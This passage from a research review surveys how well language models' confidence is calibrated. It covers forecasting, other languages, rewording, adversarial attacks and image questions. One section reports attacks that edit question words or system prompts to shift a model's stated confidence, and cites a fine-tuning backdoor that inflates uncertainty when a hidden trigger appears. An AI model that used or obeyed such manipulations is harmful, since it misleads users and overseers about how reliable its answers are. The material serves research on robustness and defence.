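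Uncertain cutoffs could also make the comparison less reliable. Li and colleagues list January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Douven lists August 2025. The January date would put at least 480 of the model's 1,152 later questions before the cutoff. For GPT-5.2, Nel gives October 2025 and Douven gives September 2024. Given what the news questions showed about partial cutoffs, a single date may not be the right way to divide the questions.

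### Do search and special training help?

Letting a model search for recent information is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to test on past events because a live search may return reports of the outcome. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving models a frozen archive of Reddit posts and hiding everything written after the forecast date. It tested nine open-weight models on 216 Polymarket questions, with and without the archive.

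Search improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved the most in relative terms, from 0.234 to 0.179, and its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 72.8%. These gains probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use, because Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which an automated check had found strong evidence in the archive for the actual outcome.

Search made predictions worse where the archive held mostly speculation. Many of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would reach number one in the US charts, and nearly all of these resolved "no". The models usually predicted this correctly without search, but with it they treated enthusiastic fan posts as evidence for "yes".

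The study doesn't report how much of the improvement in Brier scores came from better calibration. With search, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 60.0%, but its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230. Ye and colleagues explain that the model made more mistakes but was less confident in them. A wrong forecast has a Brier score of 0.30 at a confidence of 0.55 and 0.90 at 0.95.

*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured ECE directly, though on older models. The table compares forecasts without search to forecasts with a basic retrieval method, averaged over four sets of questions.

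| Model | ECE, without → with retrieval | Accuracy (%), without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.197 → 0.266 | 59.0 → 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.187 → 0.167 | 61.9 → 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.163 → 0.183 | 63.1 → 56.8 |

Basic retrieval made all three models less accurate, and it improved calibration only for Gemini. A more elaborate method, which links related pieces of evidence, improved both calibration and accuracy for DeepSeek-V3 (expected calibration error, or ECE, 0.136; accuracy 68.2%) and worsened both for GPT-4o-mini. It slightly improved Gemini's calibration (ECE 0.176) but lowered its accuracy to 56.8%. The effect of search seems to depend on what it retrieves and how well the model uses it.

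Liu and colleagues also propose a method that arranges evidence into causal chains and gives less weight to repeated or remote evidence. It lowered average ECE to about 0.10 for all three models and raised accuracy to between 72% and 76%. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/128, so each question set probably has only 128 questions. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.09 if its forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins. The method may be better calibrated than its ECE suggests, but the sets are too small to show it.

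There is less evidence on training models specifically to forecast. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Halawi and colleagues that combined such training with search and came close to the calibration of human crowds. They also cite 2025 work in which training on Polymarket questions narrowed but did not close the gap with the best human forecasters. Neither result shows how much the training improved calibration rather than accuracy. Some models may already have better calibrated information than they state, since a probe in the study of news forecasts had half the ECE of verbalized confidence.

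### Comparison with human forecasters

Markets have an unfair advantage over models if market prices reflect news from after the models' training cutoff. Douven removed most of this advantage by using the market price on each model's cutoff date. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's, even though some of the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training. For questions with no trades by the cutoff, he used the opening price, which was sometimes set after the cutoff. Excluding these questions changed the average ratio very little.

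ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids both leaked outcomes and uncertain cutoffs by asking about events that have not happened yet. It has 1,000 automatically updated questions. In its early results, expert human forecasters did significantly better than the best language models. Those results predate all the models Nel tested, so they are weak evidence about how newer models compare with experts. Nel notes that ForecastBench focuses mainly on accuracy, so a model could move up its rankings without becoming better calibrated.

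## Does calibration carry over to other languages and local knowledge?

Developers train most language models mainly on English text, but people use them in many other languages. A question in Marathi, which is spoken in western India, can be hard for a model in two ways. In a language shift, the model can handle the same question in English. In a knowledge shift, the question is about something that little of the training text covers, such as local news.

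Many smaller models are clearly worse calibrated outside English. The newest evidence, from two frontier models and one language, suggests that translation does little harm to calibration and that local knowledge is the bigger problem. However, the comparison does not fully separate the two effects.

### Early results outside English

Two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, were poorly calibrated on classification tasks, especially in low-resource languages (those with little training text), according to 2022 work by Ahuja and colleagues described in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023).

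Yang and colleagues fine-tuned five multilingual models to answer questions in English, then tested them on the same questions in 12 languages. In English, the models got 67.5% of the answers exactly right and had an average ECE of 0.073. In the other eleven languages, the averages were 44.1% and 0.180. If the models were overconfident throughout, their confidence fell by about 13 points while their accuracy fell by 23.

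ECE was higher in languages whose grammar differs more from English (correlations of 0.56 to 0.77, depending on the model) and lower in languages with a larger share of the pretraining text (−0.31 to −0.72). These factors probably overlap, since many of the languages closest to English also have a lot of text. Chinese is a useful exception because it is distant from English but has plenty of text. Its ECE of 0.140 was about the same as that of Spanish, which had the lowest ECE of any language other than English.

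Adding relatively few examples in other languages made one model, mBERT, much better calibrated. When Yang and colleagues added 1,000 examples in five languages to about 88,000 English ones, mBERT's average ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.059. In another experiment, they started with 9,929 English examples and added either translations into five languages or the same amount of extra English. The translations cut mBERT's ECE from 0.178 to 0.056, while the extra English cut it only to 0.122. For mT5, which generates its answers instead of selecting them from a passage, the translations cut ECE only from 0.241 to 0.224.

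*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) translated four English question sets into four other languages. The table averages its results over the four sets and three kinds of confidence (token probability, P(True) and verbalized confidence).

| Language | GPT-3.5: ECE | GPT-3.5: AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.230 | 0.687 | 0.228 | 0.673 |
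| French | 0.298 | 0.681 | 0.226 | 0.637 |
| Chinese | 0.297 | 0.679 | 0.336 | 0.651 |
| Japanese | 0.308 | 0.708 | 0.341 | 0.680 |
| Thai | 0.411 | 0.679 | 0.348 | 0.669 |

GPT-3.5 was best calibrated in English, while Llama was about equally well calibrated in English and French. AUROC hardly varied with language, so both models' confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones about as well in Thai as in English. The calibration problem was mostly the overall level of their confidence.

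### Reading confidence from earlier layers

A larger comparison, *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found that ranking also gets worse. It tested eight model families of 7 to 14 billion parameters on MMLU questions that people had translated into 14 languages, using the token probability of the chosen option as confidence.

| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
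|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.804 | 0.641 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 | 0.662 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 | 0.823 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.782 | 0.702 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.711 | 0.574 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.747 | 0.683 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 | 0.738 | 0.637 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.647 | 0.564 |

Qwen3's developers trained it on 119 languages, compared with 29 for Qwen2.5. The gap in ECE between English and the other languages was much smaller for Qwen3, but the gap in AUROC was not. More multilingual training may therefore have improved the level of confidence without making the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones more even across languages.

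Zhou and colleagues also compared high-resource and low-resource languages for two of the models. Aya's average ECE rose from 0.243 in high-resource languages to 0.296 in low-resource ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.709 to 0.652. LLaMA3's AUROC fell by a similar amount, from 0.674 to 0.611, but its ECE rose only slightly, from 0.217 to 0.230.

The ECE reported for LLaMA3 outside English may be too high, because it doesn't fit the reported Brier scores. In Arabic, the model was right 38.2% of the time, with an ECE of 0.331 and a Brier score of 0.244. The uncertainty part of that Brier score is 0.382 × 0.618 = 0.236, and the reliability part should be at least about 0.331² = 0.109. Resolution, which is subtracted from their sum, would then have to be about 0.10. That seems implausible, because resolution was only about 0.06 in English, where the model ranked its answers far better. Either the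 ECE or the Brier score is probably wrong or calculated differently.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces the token probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same output step to every earlier layer and recorded the probability that each layer assigned to the model's final answer. Calibration improved up to the last layer in English, but in most other languages it was best a little earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, and then got worse.

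Their explanation is that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, while training on mostly English text has shaped the last layers, which turn that meaning into words. This fits the results, but they did not test it by changing the training.

They also propose averaging, for each language, the layers that were better calibrated than the last layer on a set of labelled questions. This lowered average ECE from 0.224 to 0.060 for LLaMA3 and from 0.244 to 0.114 for Aya. Ranking improved only for LLaMA3, whose AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.729.

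An earlier layer can also look well calibrated just because it gives every answer a low probability. On school mathematics problems in Bengali, LLaMA3 got 18% right, and one measure of its confidence had an ECE of 0.660 at the last layer but 0.016 at layer 23. A layer that gave every answer a probability of about 0.18 would have a similarly low ECE. Zhou and colleagues picked layer 23 using the same problems they used to measure its ECE. When they chose layers on separate problems, average ECE fell from 0.384 to 0.193 in languages other than English and rose from 0.148 to 0.181 in English.

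### A probe trained in one language

Choosing layers in this way requires labelled questions in every language. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tested whether labels in one language are enough. They trained a probe on a model's French answers and used it unchanged in five other languages. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on factual questions (MKQA) and academic questions (Global-MMLU), both without answer options.

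| Language | MKQA: accuracy (%) | MKQA: AUROC | MKQA: ECE | Global-MMLU: accuracy (%) | Global-MMLU: AUROC | Global-MMLU: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (training) | 18 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 18 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 26 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 26 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 40 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 16 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 23 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 13 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
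| Japanese | 12 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 22 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The probe ranked Spanish factual answers as well as French ones. It did worst on Japanese factual answers, where a probe trained on Japanese had an AUROC 0.23 higher. ECE was higher in every new language than in French.

Kyriakou and colleagues repeated the test with each of the six languages as the training language. They conclude that ranking gets worse as languages become less related, while calibration depends on how similar the model's accuracy is in the two languages. One would expect the second effect from a label shift, since the share of correct answers changes. The French results fit the conclusion about calibration only loosely. Accuracy was the same in French and Spanish on the factual questions, but ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.20. On the academic questions, accuracy was the same in Russian and Japanese, but ECE was 0.42 in Russian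 and 0.31 in Japanese.

The probe was still far better calibrated than Qwen3's verbalized confidence, which had an ECE of 0.61 on the Russian factual questions. But a low ECE is easy to get when a model is nearly always wrong. P(True) had an ECE of only 0.12 on those questions, even though its AUROC was 0.43, worse than chance. The study covers two models of 8 billion parameters and mostly European languages that have a lot of text available, so it is weak evidence about languages like Marathi.

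### Translated questions and local questions in Marathi

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tried to separate language from knowledge in two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before trying to solve each question, the model estimated its chance of answering correctly. It then answered the question and, after being shown its answer, estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

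To test the effect of language, Kale used Google Translate to translate 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles from English into Marathi. Two native speakers checked samples of the translations. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference answer in either language, so a model was not penalized for writing a name in English.

To test local knowledge, three native speakers wrote 201 new questions in Marathi, based on Marathi news reports from before the models' training cutoffs. One question is about the part of the city of Nashik where an environmental court halted tree felling in 2022, and another is about which city a regional party leader was visiting in 2023. The table gives ECE on the trivia questions and the local ones.

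| Model | Confidence given | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4 | After answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | After answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 |

Translation barely changed GPT-5.4's calibration. Claude's ECE on trivia rose by about 0.05, a large increase relative to its ECE in English, but Claude was still better calibrated in Marathi than GPT-5.4 was in English. On mathematics and logic, the change in ECE ranged from −0.016 to +0.040, and both models were already poorly calibrated on most of these problems in English. Machine translation errors would probably have made the effect look larger, so the small changes are fairly convincing.

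On the local questions, ECE before answering more than doubled for GPT-5.4 and rose fivefold for Claude. Confidence before answering also barely distinguished the questions the models got right from those they got wrong, with AUROC close to chance at 0.521 for GPT-5.4 and 0.558 for Claude.

Both models were better calibrated after answering a local question than before, although answering had made almost no difference on English trivia. Ranking improved only a little (to 0.579 and 0.616), so the models seem mostly to have lowered their confidence overall after trying to answer. They did not lower it enough when they had invented facts. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from across the study, those with invented facts had the highest average confidence, at 0.84 before answering and 0.76 afterwards.

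Kale cautions that the gap can't be attributed to locality alone, because the local and translated questions also differ in other ways. For example, the local questions are about minor recent events, while trivia questions tend to be about widely known things. GPT-5.4 might do just as badly on an English question about which town an American state politician visited in 2023. The scoring also differed, since native speakers graded the local answers by hand and could give partial credit. Kale does not report accuracy on the local questions, so it is unclear how much of the extra error came from their difficulty.

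### Is the problem language or missing knowledge?

There is good evidence that language itself affects calibration in smaller models. On the same translated questions, Aya was about equally accurate in Spanish (51.1%) and Chinese (52.2%), but its ECE was 0.282 in Spanish and 0.171 in Chinese. A difference in knowledge would normally affect accuracy too, so it can't easily explain this gap.

LLaMA3 was also underconfident outside English. In one test across all the languages, its average confidence was 36.0% and its accuracy was 43.2%. If the model had merely lacked knowledge, one would expect its accuracy to be lower and its confidence to stay too high.

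The language of a question can also determine whether a model answers it correctly. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about the culture, history and geography of places where five languages are spoken, then put every question to Llama 3.1 8B in all five. Across languages, accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 77.7% and ECE from 0.407 to 0.122. When the model first identified the language associated with each question and then answered in that language, accuracy was 79.5% and ECE was 0.103. Llama could evidently use many facts in one language but not in another.

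The two frontier models seem to have much less of this problem, at least in Marathi, so their errors on local questions more likely come from missing knowledge. The next test is to ask Kale's local questions in English. If ECE stayed near 0.4, language could not be the main cause. Comparing the local questions with equally obscure ones about English-speaking places would then show whether local knowledge is a special problem or the questions are just hard.

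### Sending uncertain questions to a larger model

Differences between languages matter in practice when a company uses confidence to decide which questions go to a more expensive model. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. A small model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered every question, and the half with the lowest confidence went to a model of 3 to 4 billion parameters from the same family. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the top two options.

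| Task | Gain in accuracy over sending a random half (points) |
|---|---|
| Topic classification | +2.5 to +5.6 |
| Reading comprehension | +1.4 to +4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | −1.0 to +1.1 |

On the knowledge and reasoning questions, confidence was almost useless for choosing which questions to send. Even in the highest-confidence fifth of their answers, the small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time. Choosing the questions perfectly would have raised accuracy from 20–25% to 33–36%.

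Ranking all four languages together also assumes that a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in each. If the smaller model is equally accurate in Bangla and English but less confident in Bangla, more of the Bangla questions go to the larger model. The gap was largest for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, where the share of questions sent to the larger model differed by 30 percentage points between languages.

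On average, English questions went to the larger model less often than questions in other languages (44% compared with 51% to 53%). Hossen and colleagues then ranked questions separately within each language and sent half from each to the larger model. Accuracy rose by 1.35 points in English and fell by 0.26 to 0.56 points in the other languages. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in seven of the nine combinations of task and model family, so a company could give each language an equal share of the larger model with little loss of overall accuracy. This may not hold for larger models or for questions without answer options, which the study did not test.

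## How do rewording and deliberate attacks change confidence?

Translating a question can change a model's confidence even though the meaning stays the same. Much smaller changes to the prompt can too. Some are accidental, such as typing errors and paraphrases. Others add context, such as wrong answer options or a false claim. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for a change to the input that shifts the model's confidence.

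If a paraphrase keeps the meaning and the model gives the same answer, the model's confidence should stay the same. If half of the question is missing, or a credible source in the prompt contradicts the answer, its confidence should fall. A deliberate change of wording that adds no evidence should not affect confidence. However, changes that look harmless can make a model's answers worse, and if its confidence doesn't fall too, it will be too high.

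### Typing errors and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points, even in the largest models it tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models did. Paraphrases written by a language model did little harm and sometimes helped. The benchmark did not measure whether confidence fell too.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, compared models' verbalized confidence on ordinary sentences and on versions that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes. The alterations reduced accuracy, but confidence fell by at most 5%. They treat this small drop in confidence as a sign of robustness, but it is a calibration flaw if accuracy fell by more than confidence did.

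Changing the words without changing the task is also hard. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a model graded students' answers after a program had edited them. Synonym swaps harmed the grading most, partly because some changed the meaning or broke the grammar. According to the documentation for *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes such edits, free paraphrasing can cause the opposite problem by improving accuracy.

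### Wrong options and false claims

Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternative answers. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested whether this also works for language models. Nine models answered questions from SimpleQA (hard factual questions), FaVIQ (moderately hard) and TriviaQA (easier), and stated their confidence. They then answered the same questions with four options, the right answer and three plausible wrong ones (distractors). The table shows results for five of the models on the hardest and easiest sets.

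| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy (%), without → with options | SimpleQA: ECE | TriviaQA: accuracy (%), without → with options | TriviaQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 → 73.4 | 0.450 → 0.037 | 89.7 → 95.6 | 0.071 → 0.083 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4 → 65.4 | 0.612 → 0.165 | 90.4 → 95.4 | 0.025 → 0.048 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 → 47.4 | 0.750 → 0.320 | 81.1 → 87.8 | 0.104 → 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7 → 55.8 | 0.760 → 0.239 | 82.9 → 91.4 | 0.070 → 0.026 |
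| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 → 44.6 | 0.799 → 0.367 | 75.5 → 81.4 | 0.153 → 0.101 |

On SimpleQA, adding answer options greatly reduced ECE for every model, mostly by making the questions easier. The right answer was now listed, and a blind guess had a 25% chance of being correct. If Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident throughout, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives an average confidence of about 85% without options and 81% with them. Its confidence therefore fell by about 4 points while its accuracy rose by 39. With options, the same calculation puts the average confidence of all nine models between 77% and 82%, although their accuracy ranged from 44% to 73%. The smaller models were still badly calibrated because they were about as confident as the larger ones but less accurate.

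On TriviaQA, the options made GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo slightly worse calibrated. Chhikara suggests that seeing the options inflated their confidence, but overconfidence can explain at most about half of GPT-4o's ECE of 0.083. The model got 4.5% of the questions wrong, so overconfidence can contribute no more than 0.045, and the rest must be underconfidence. On easy questions, the options seem to have raised accuracy above the model's confidence for some answers.

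Distractors can also cause a model to miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B went from wrong to right on 119 questions and from right to wrong on 57. For GPT-4o, the numbers were 48 and 8. A better test of the psychological idea would have the model generate the alternatives itself, without being given the right answer.

A prompt can also contain a false claim. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, use such claims to find answers that are likely to be wrong. They first ask a model to classify a text, then repeat the question with misleading additions, such as a statement that Wikipedia gives a different answer. They measure how easily the model changes its answer with

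$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(\tilde{y}_j \neq \hat{y})\,\tilde{p}_j,$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the original answer and $\tilde{y}_j$ and $\tilde{p}_j$ are the answer and confidence under the $j$-th of $k$ misleading prompts. If two of four prompts change the answer, each time with a confidence of 0.8, then $\mu$ is 0.4. When $\mu$ was 0.2 or lower, the original answers were often right more than 80% or 90% of the time. Accuracy dropped sharply as $\mu$ rose.

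Changing an answer in this way can be rational, because a statement attributed to Wikipedia is some evidence. A model that was 55% sure should change its answer more readily than one that was 99% sure. This may be why the changes reveal uncertainty that the original confidence did not reflect.

Jawad and Caragea multiply the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $\mu$ and on how much the model's confidence changed. This lowered average ECE from 23% to 7% across six models and seven classification tasks. The factor can only lower confidence, so the method can't correct underconfidence. Fitting the factor also requires labelled examples from each task. A simpler reduction in confidence would also help an overconfident model, so the relation between $\mu$ and accuracy is more direct evidence than the drop in ECE that the misleading prompts are informative.

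### Attacks on stated confidence

In their main experiments, Obadinma and Zhu tried to lower a model's verbalized confidence by changing its input. Some attacks slightly changed the wording or spelling of a question, and others added text to the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from each of three datasets: medical exam questions (MedMCQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and questions that take several steps to answer (StrategyQA). They then ran a smaller check on two stronger models. The table shows the results for one type of attack, which altered words in the question.

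| Model | Average drop in confidence (points) | Questions with a drop (%) | Average drop on those questions (points) | Right answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 32.5 | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | 37.9 | 11.1 | 13.3 |

The attack was less effective on the stronger models, but an 11-point drop could still push an answer below a threshold for human review. Some of the changed answers may be reasonable, because removing or replacing a word can change a question's meaning.

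Obadinma and Zhu report that attacks cut average confidence by up to 30% and changed up to 100% of initially correct answers. The largest cut, 29.5 points, came from adding text to the system prompt of Llama-3-8B when it reasoned step by step. This attack lowered confidence by an average of 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 across all question sets and ways of asking for confidence.

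One of the 100% figures comes from Llama-3-8B reasoning step by step on TruthfulQA. The published percentages imply that it answered 7 of the 200 questions correctly before the attack, compared with 126 when it answered directly. Guessing would probably have gotten more than 7 right, so the step-by-step answers may have been parsed incorrectly during scoring.

A control experiment also suggests that the attack's search for effective text mattered much more for lowering confidence than for changing answers. Randomly chosen words in the system prompt changed 45.2% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers, compared with 55.9% for the attack, but lowered its confidence by only 0.3 points on average.

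The models' stated confidence often failed to fall when it should have. Obadinma and Zhu removed the words of each question one by one, in order of importance. Even with most of the question gone, average confidence stayed within about 15 points of the original, while the answers changed more and more often. Phrases that told the models to be more or less confident changed their stated confidence much more than removing words did.

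The defences tested on Llama-3-8B did little to keep its confidence stable and sometimes shifted it further. One defence reworded the prompt before the model saw it. On medical questions that the model answered directly, this left average confidence on attacked prompts 34.5 points below its original level. Without the defence, this type of attack had lowered Llama-3-8B's confidence by only 3.4 points on average. On StrategyQA, the defence raised confidence by 24.8 points on unattacked questions. A second defence randomly altered the prompt and also changed confidence on most questions, attacked or not. Filters for suspicious text missed most of the attacked prompts.

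These attacks only lowered confidence. Raising confidence in a wrong answer could be more harmful, because a user might accept it without checking. Obadinma and Zhu expect less room for such attacks to raise confidence, since the models are already highly confident. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of these effects in current models is uncertain. Small edits can still reduce the accuracy of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, but the results don't show how they affect its confidence.

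### Do other kinds of confidence hold up better?

*Calibration Is Not Enough* compared ten kinds of confidence across eleven models. To test robustness, it kept each question fixed and worded the instructions in ten ways. To test sensitivity, it sampled several answers to the same question and measured how much larger the differences in confidence were between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The table gives results for five kinds of confidence on SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (general factual questions), with SciQ first in each cell. Its second column shows how much confidence typically changes (the standard deviation) when only the instructions change.

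| Kind of confidence | Change with instructions | Sensitivity to meaning | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| Token probability | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.88 |
| P(IK) | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.82 |

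Verbalized confidence hardly changed with the instructions, but it also hardly changed with the meaning of the answer. Token probability and P(True) varied somewhat more with the instructions but much more with the meaning of the answer, and they were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. P(IK) did not change with the answer because it depends only on the question. Token probability therefore seems more useful than verbalized confidence under ordinary changes in wording, even though it is less stable.

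The attacks on verbalized confidence don't show that token probability is safer, because it can be attacked too. Obadinma and Zhu cite 2021 work in which Galil and El-Yaniv disrupted the confidence of neural networks without reducing their accuracy. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes tampering with language models during fine-tuning so that a preset signal in the input greatly increased the uncertainty in their token probabilities without changing their answers. This attack requires access to the model's training, whereas the attacks on verbalized confidence required only its responses. Obadinma and Zhu also found that their attacks widened the gap between verbalized confidence and token probability, but this doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

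There is less evidence on sampling agreement. *Calibration Is Not Enough* left it out because its measures already compare several answers to each question. Obadinma and Zhu sampled several answers but averaged the confidence stated in each rather than counting how often the answers agreed. Averaging gave little protection. When they altered words in TruthfulQA questions, GPT-3.5's average confidence fell by 3.5 points with repeated sampling and 0.7 points with a single direct answer. Sampling agreement also misses errors that a model repeats across samples, as it did on the medical questions, and an altered question could cause such errors.

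### Average-case and worst-case calibration

ECE averages over many questions, so it can be low despite large errors. *Calibration Is Not Enough* illustrates this with a simulated confidence score that depends on how hard each question is but not on the answer. The score has an ECE of only 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Yet it gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same confidence, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

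An attacker can exploit errors that are rare in an ordinary test. Suppose every question has 100 acceptable wordings. A model answers each wording with 95% confidence, and for every question it is right on 95 wordings and wrong on five. If a test picks wordings at random, the model is right 95% of the time and perfectly calibrated. But an attacker who always picks one of the five bad wordings makes the model wrong every time, which raises its ECE to 0.95.

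More generally, let $B(x)$ be the set of allowed versions of a question $x$, and let $a$ be a rule that picks one version of each question. The worst-case calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{worst}} = \max_{a:\,a(x) \in B(x)} \mathrm{ECE}(a).$$

An ordinary test measures ECE for only one rule, such as leaving every question unchanged. A larger test of the same kind estimates the average more precisely but still provides little information about the maximum. In the example, asking each question in several wordings would help because the answers would sometimes disagree.

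Attack experiments give only a lower bound on the worst case, since a better search might find a more harmful input. Obadinma and Zhu cite work by Emde and colleagues (2023) that instead tries to prove an upper bound on the calibration error an attacker can cause. Such a proof requires defining the allowed changes exactly, which is harder for the wording of a question than for the pixels of an image.

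## Does confidence track what is in an image?

A vision-language model answers questions about images, so it can fail by misreading the image as well as by reasoning badly or not knowing a fact. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design. An image encoder, a separate neural network, turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. A projection layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted lists together with the question and writes its answer one token at a time.

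A vision-language model's confidence can reflect which answer usually goes with the question instead of what the image shows, because a language model produces the answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* that this happens most when the visual evidence is weak, for example when the object is blurred or partly hidden. The model may then be nearly 100% confident that an object is present when it isn't.

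A detailed description doesn't prove that a model used the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) removed the images from visual questions and found that models often described a picture that fit their chosen answer. These descriptions were not noticeably different from the ones the models wrote when given a real image.

### A clear photo and a blurred one

Suppose an app has to say whether the animal in a photo is a cat or a dog, and 80% of the photos show cats. In a clear photo, the animal looks like what it is 98% of the time. In a blurred photo, this falls to 60%. If a clear photo looks like a dog, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is one:

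$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.98}{0.2 \times 0.98 + 0.8 \times 0.02} \approx 0.92.$$

For a blurred photo that looks like a dog, the same calculation with 0.6 and 0.4 gives only a 0.27 probability that it shows a dog. A calibrated model should therefore answer "dog" with 92% confidence for the clear photo and "cat" with 73% confidence for the blurred one.

A model that answers "cat" with 80% confidence whatever the photo shows is also calibrated, as long as 80% of the photos show cats. The difference between the two models appears when a kennel adopts the app and 80% of the photos show dogs. The table shows the results if neither model adjusts to the new mix.

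| Photo | Answer | Confidence | Share right at the kennel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, looks like a dog | Dog | 92% | 99% |
| Clear, looks like a cat | Cat | 99% | 92% |
| Blurred, looks like a dog | Cat | 73% | 14% |
| Blurred, looks like a cat | Cat | 86% | 27% |
| Any photo, ignored by the model | Cat | 80% | 20% |

The model that uses the photos stays within about 7 points of perfect calibration when they are clear. When they are blurred, it relies on the old share of cats and does nearly as badly as the model that ignores them.

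### How well calibrated are vision-language models?

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2025) measured the verbalized confidence of ten models on questions about images and videos. The table shows results for five of the models on MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MathVision, which has math problems with diagrams.

| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy (%) | MMMU-Pro: ECE | MathVision: accuracy (%) | MathVision: ECE |
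|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 0.047 | 56.0 | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 | 0.174 | 52.4 | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 0.245 | 51.0 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 0.321 | 43.0 | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8 | 0.392 | 40.8 | 0.580 |

If GPT-4.1 was overconfident throughout, its accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of 97% on both sets. Its implied confidence was also nearly the same across question types on VideoMMMU, for which each model saw 32 frames per video. It was 97% on perception questions and 96% on adaptation questions, although accuracy was 74.9% on the former and 40.8% on the latter.

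The confidence of o3 did change with the task. Its average confidence must have been at least 67% on the perception questions, where its accuracy was 74.6%, and at most 51% on the adaptation questions, where its accuracy was 41.7%.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to use images in their reasoning. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the better calibration, since o1 was about as accurate as o4-mini on MathVision but had a much higher ECE. However, o3 and o4-mini are the only two models in the study with this ability, both come from OpenAI, and o4-mini was still badly calibrated on MathVision.

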